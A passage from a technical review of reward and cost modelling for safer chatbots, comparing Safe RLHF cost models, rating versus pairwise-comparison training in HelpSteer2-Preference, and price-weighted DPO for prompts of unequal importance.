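Later work kept the basic design. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the same kind of cost model and counts an individual reply as safe only if its cost is zero or less. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that take images and adds a setting for the weight of the harmful/harmless labels relative to the comparisons.

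The best evidence that the zero point works comes from Ji and colleagues, who had people grade the safety of replies and compared the grades with the cost model's scores. A cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, where the grading scale separated unsafe from safe. Ji and colleagues attribute this result to a model trained with a comparison loss, but their printed formula for the cost model contains only the two sign terms, so it is hard to tell how much the comparisons contributed.

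Pandit and colleagues argue that comparisons can outweigh the safety labels, but their toy example counts each reply's label only once. The loss that Dai and colleagues published includes the labels in every pair, so a reply in ten comparisons has its label counted ten times. The example fixes the safest reply's score at −0.9 and calculates the score of a slightly worse but still safe reply. With five replies, Pandit and colleagues get about 0.1, which is on the unsafe side. The published loss gives −0.45 regardless of the number of comparisons.

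Pandit and colleagues also have experimental evidence. The Safe RLHF cost model passed only 94 of 1,000 replies by the Safe RLHF chatbot, although human experts judged at least 714 of them safe. This is surprising because the chatbot's training was supposed to keep its average cost below zero. The cost model may have been less accurate on the new prompts, which included attempts to trick the chatbot, or the two teams may have used its scores differently. Pandit and colleagues' own cost model, trained only on safety labels, passed 786 replies, including those 714. It had the advantage of being trained on examples that the same team had collected and labelled.

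The chatbot trained with this label-only cost model also beat the Safe RLHF chatbot on harmlessness, with a win rate of 59.5% in human comparisons. But the team had also changed how training enforced the limit on harm, and it left separating the two effects to future work. Dai and colleagues had earlier found the opposite, with harmlessness improving much less, as judged by GPT-4, when they used a plain safety classifier's scores as the cost than when they used the combined loss. Neither result shows whether comparisons help a cost model that already has labels. Testing that would require two chatbots that differ only in whether their cost models learned from comparisons.

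### Both formats for the same replies

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) ran such a test for helpfulness in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated two replies to the same prompt on a five-point scale, then said which was better and whether it was "slightly better", "better" or "much better". They couldn't call the replies equally good. Most pairs went to three to five annotators.

The strength of annotators' preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, partly because the same people gave both answers, one right after the other. When two replies had the same rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. The comparisons therefore recorded some differences that were too small for the five-point scale.

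The team then trained several reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. It tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to give the better of two replies a higher score:

| Training data and loss | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on safety tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, squared error | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5% | 90.5% |
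| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% | 94.3% |
| The same, with weights pushed further in the same direction | 94.1% | 95.1% |

The weighted loss multiplies the ordinary comparison loss by 1, 2 or 3, so one "much better" answer counts as much as three "slightly better" answers. With this weighting, training on comparisons came within 0.3 points of training on ratings, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded.

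Models trained on ratings and then comparisons did better than models trained on either alone, although they also learned from more answers. Turning the ratings into comparisons reportedly worked poorly in early experiments, which suggests that the separately collected comparisons added information the ratings lacked.

The benchmark consists of comparisons, so it tests order but not calibration. The models differed much more in calibration. The rating-trained model's scores usually stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means "perfectly helpful". The best comparison-trained model's scores ran from −33.50 to 2.654 and were meaningful only relative to the scores of other replies to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the rating-trained model for filtering data with a fixed cut-off. However, staying within the right range is a weak test of calibration, because a 3 could still mean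 different things for different topics.

The results may not carry over to harm. The training data excluded unsafe content, so the safety scores partly reflect what the language model had learned before this training. In the safety tasks, the model also has to choose between refusing an unsafe request and complying with it, which is much easier than ordering two partly harmful replies.

The team's data cleaning is also a warning for harm projects. The team dropped 10% of the tasks because the annotators disagreed too much, and another 22% because their average preference was close to zero. Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.878, partly because the harder cases were gone. In harm data, many of those cases would be pairs of replies that are equally harmful or that people disagree about, and a model can't learn to treat such replies as close if they are missing from its training data.

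### When some prompts matter more than others

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that comparisons that record only order can't reliably identify the best model. In its example, one chatbot avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another writes slightly better replies to two other prompts. Avoiding the error is worth 100 and each small improvement is worth 0.2. The second chatbot wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far better overall.

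The proof uses two chatbots, each of which gives the better reply to one of two prompts. Two developers agree on which replies are better, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. Both would give the same answer to every comparison, so any training method that uses only those answers must choose the same chatbot for both developers, which will be the wrong choice for one of them.

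Whitfill and Slocum argue that the distances between Bradley-Terry scores reflect how consistently one response beats another rather than how much worse the losing response is, since an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice can both lose nearly every comparison. Most datasets also contain only one judgment per pair, which isn't enough to estimate how the votes would split.

The proof covers comparisons between replies to the same prompt. Comparing replies to different prompts would let people say that the medical error is worse than the spelling mistake, but a ranking alone still wouldn't show whether the error is worse than a thousand spelling mistakes.

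Whitfill and Slocum also show that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change which chatbot is best. A chatbot has to answer every prompt it gets, so only the gaps between the scores of its possible answers matter. An arbitrary zero point for each prompt is therefore a serious problem for a filter, but not for this kind of training. The training does require a gap of 1 to mean the same amount of harm on every prompt.

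To measure the gap between two replies, researchers asked five labellers how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one with the other, and collected more than 25,000 judgments. They divided each labeller's figures by that person's standard deviation to put them on a common scale. Labellers said naming a price took about 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. The price is still a comparison, because it measures the gap between two replies and doesn't show whether either is acceptable.

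The training method was a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The variant fits the gap between two replies to the stated price w, using squared error:

(r(better reply) − r(worse reply) − w)²

In a small test, labellers could judge two whole models because these differed on only three prompts. Training with prices favoured the model that the labeller preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In a full training run, the gains were mixed:

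| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Training with prices |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the preferred reply | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Cases where one reply was better in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Cases where the difference was one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training with prices did better on the cases that mattered more and worse on style, as the argument predicts. The benefit is modest, though, and the price-weighted measure uses the same kind of label as the training.

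### The case for comparisons

The proof shows that no method using only order can be right for every possible set of priorities. It doesn't show that such methods are usually wrong, and ordinary DPO chose correctly in 83.3% of cases in the small test. Comparisons will often be good enough if the important prompts don't favor different behavior from the rest.

Asking labellers for prices also brings back the problems that made punitive damages in dollars erratic. Dividing each labeller's prices by their standard deviation helps only if the labellers see similar cases, which is also true of standardising ratings. Ordinary ratings don't solve the problem either because, as Whitfill and Slocum say, five points on a rating scale aren't worth exactly five times as much as one.

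The three levels of preference strength in HelpSteer2-Preference are a compromise that takes less work. For harm, a team could weight each comparison by the severity of the worse reply, so that a mistake about a dangerous dose counted more than a mistake about rudeness. PKU-SafeRLHF already contains both comparisons and severity labels. The team would still have to choose the weights, which means deciding how many rude replies are as bad as one dangerous reply.

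Developers can also keep the comparisons and change the loss. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with classification. If a rater judges D worse than C, the method labels D "worse" and C "not worse" and trains an ordinary classifier on them as separate examples. A reply judged worse in most of its comparisons gets a high score. In the paper's tests, these classifiers generally made better reward models than Bradley-Terry did.

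Pairwise labels record which of two replies is worse, so one reply gets the label "worse" even when both are harmless. A score of 50% therefore means that a reply has about an even chance of being judged worse than another reply in the data. A developer who used that score as a safety cut-off would flag many harmless replies in a mostly harmless batch.

In the same tests, comparing replies to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing replies to the same prompt, especially when the replies to each prompt were very similar. But the judgments came from another reward model, which can easily score any two replies. People may give noisier answers when they have to compare different kinds of harm.
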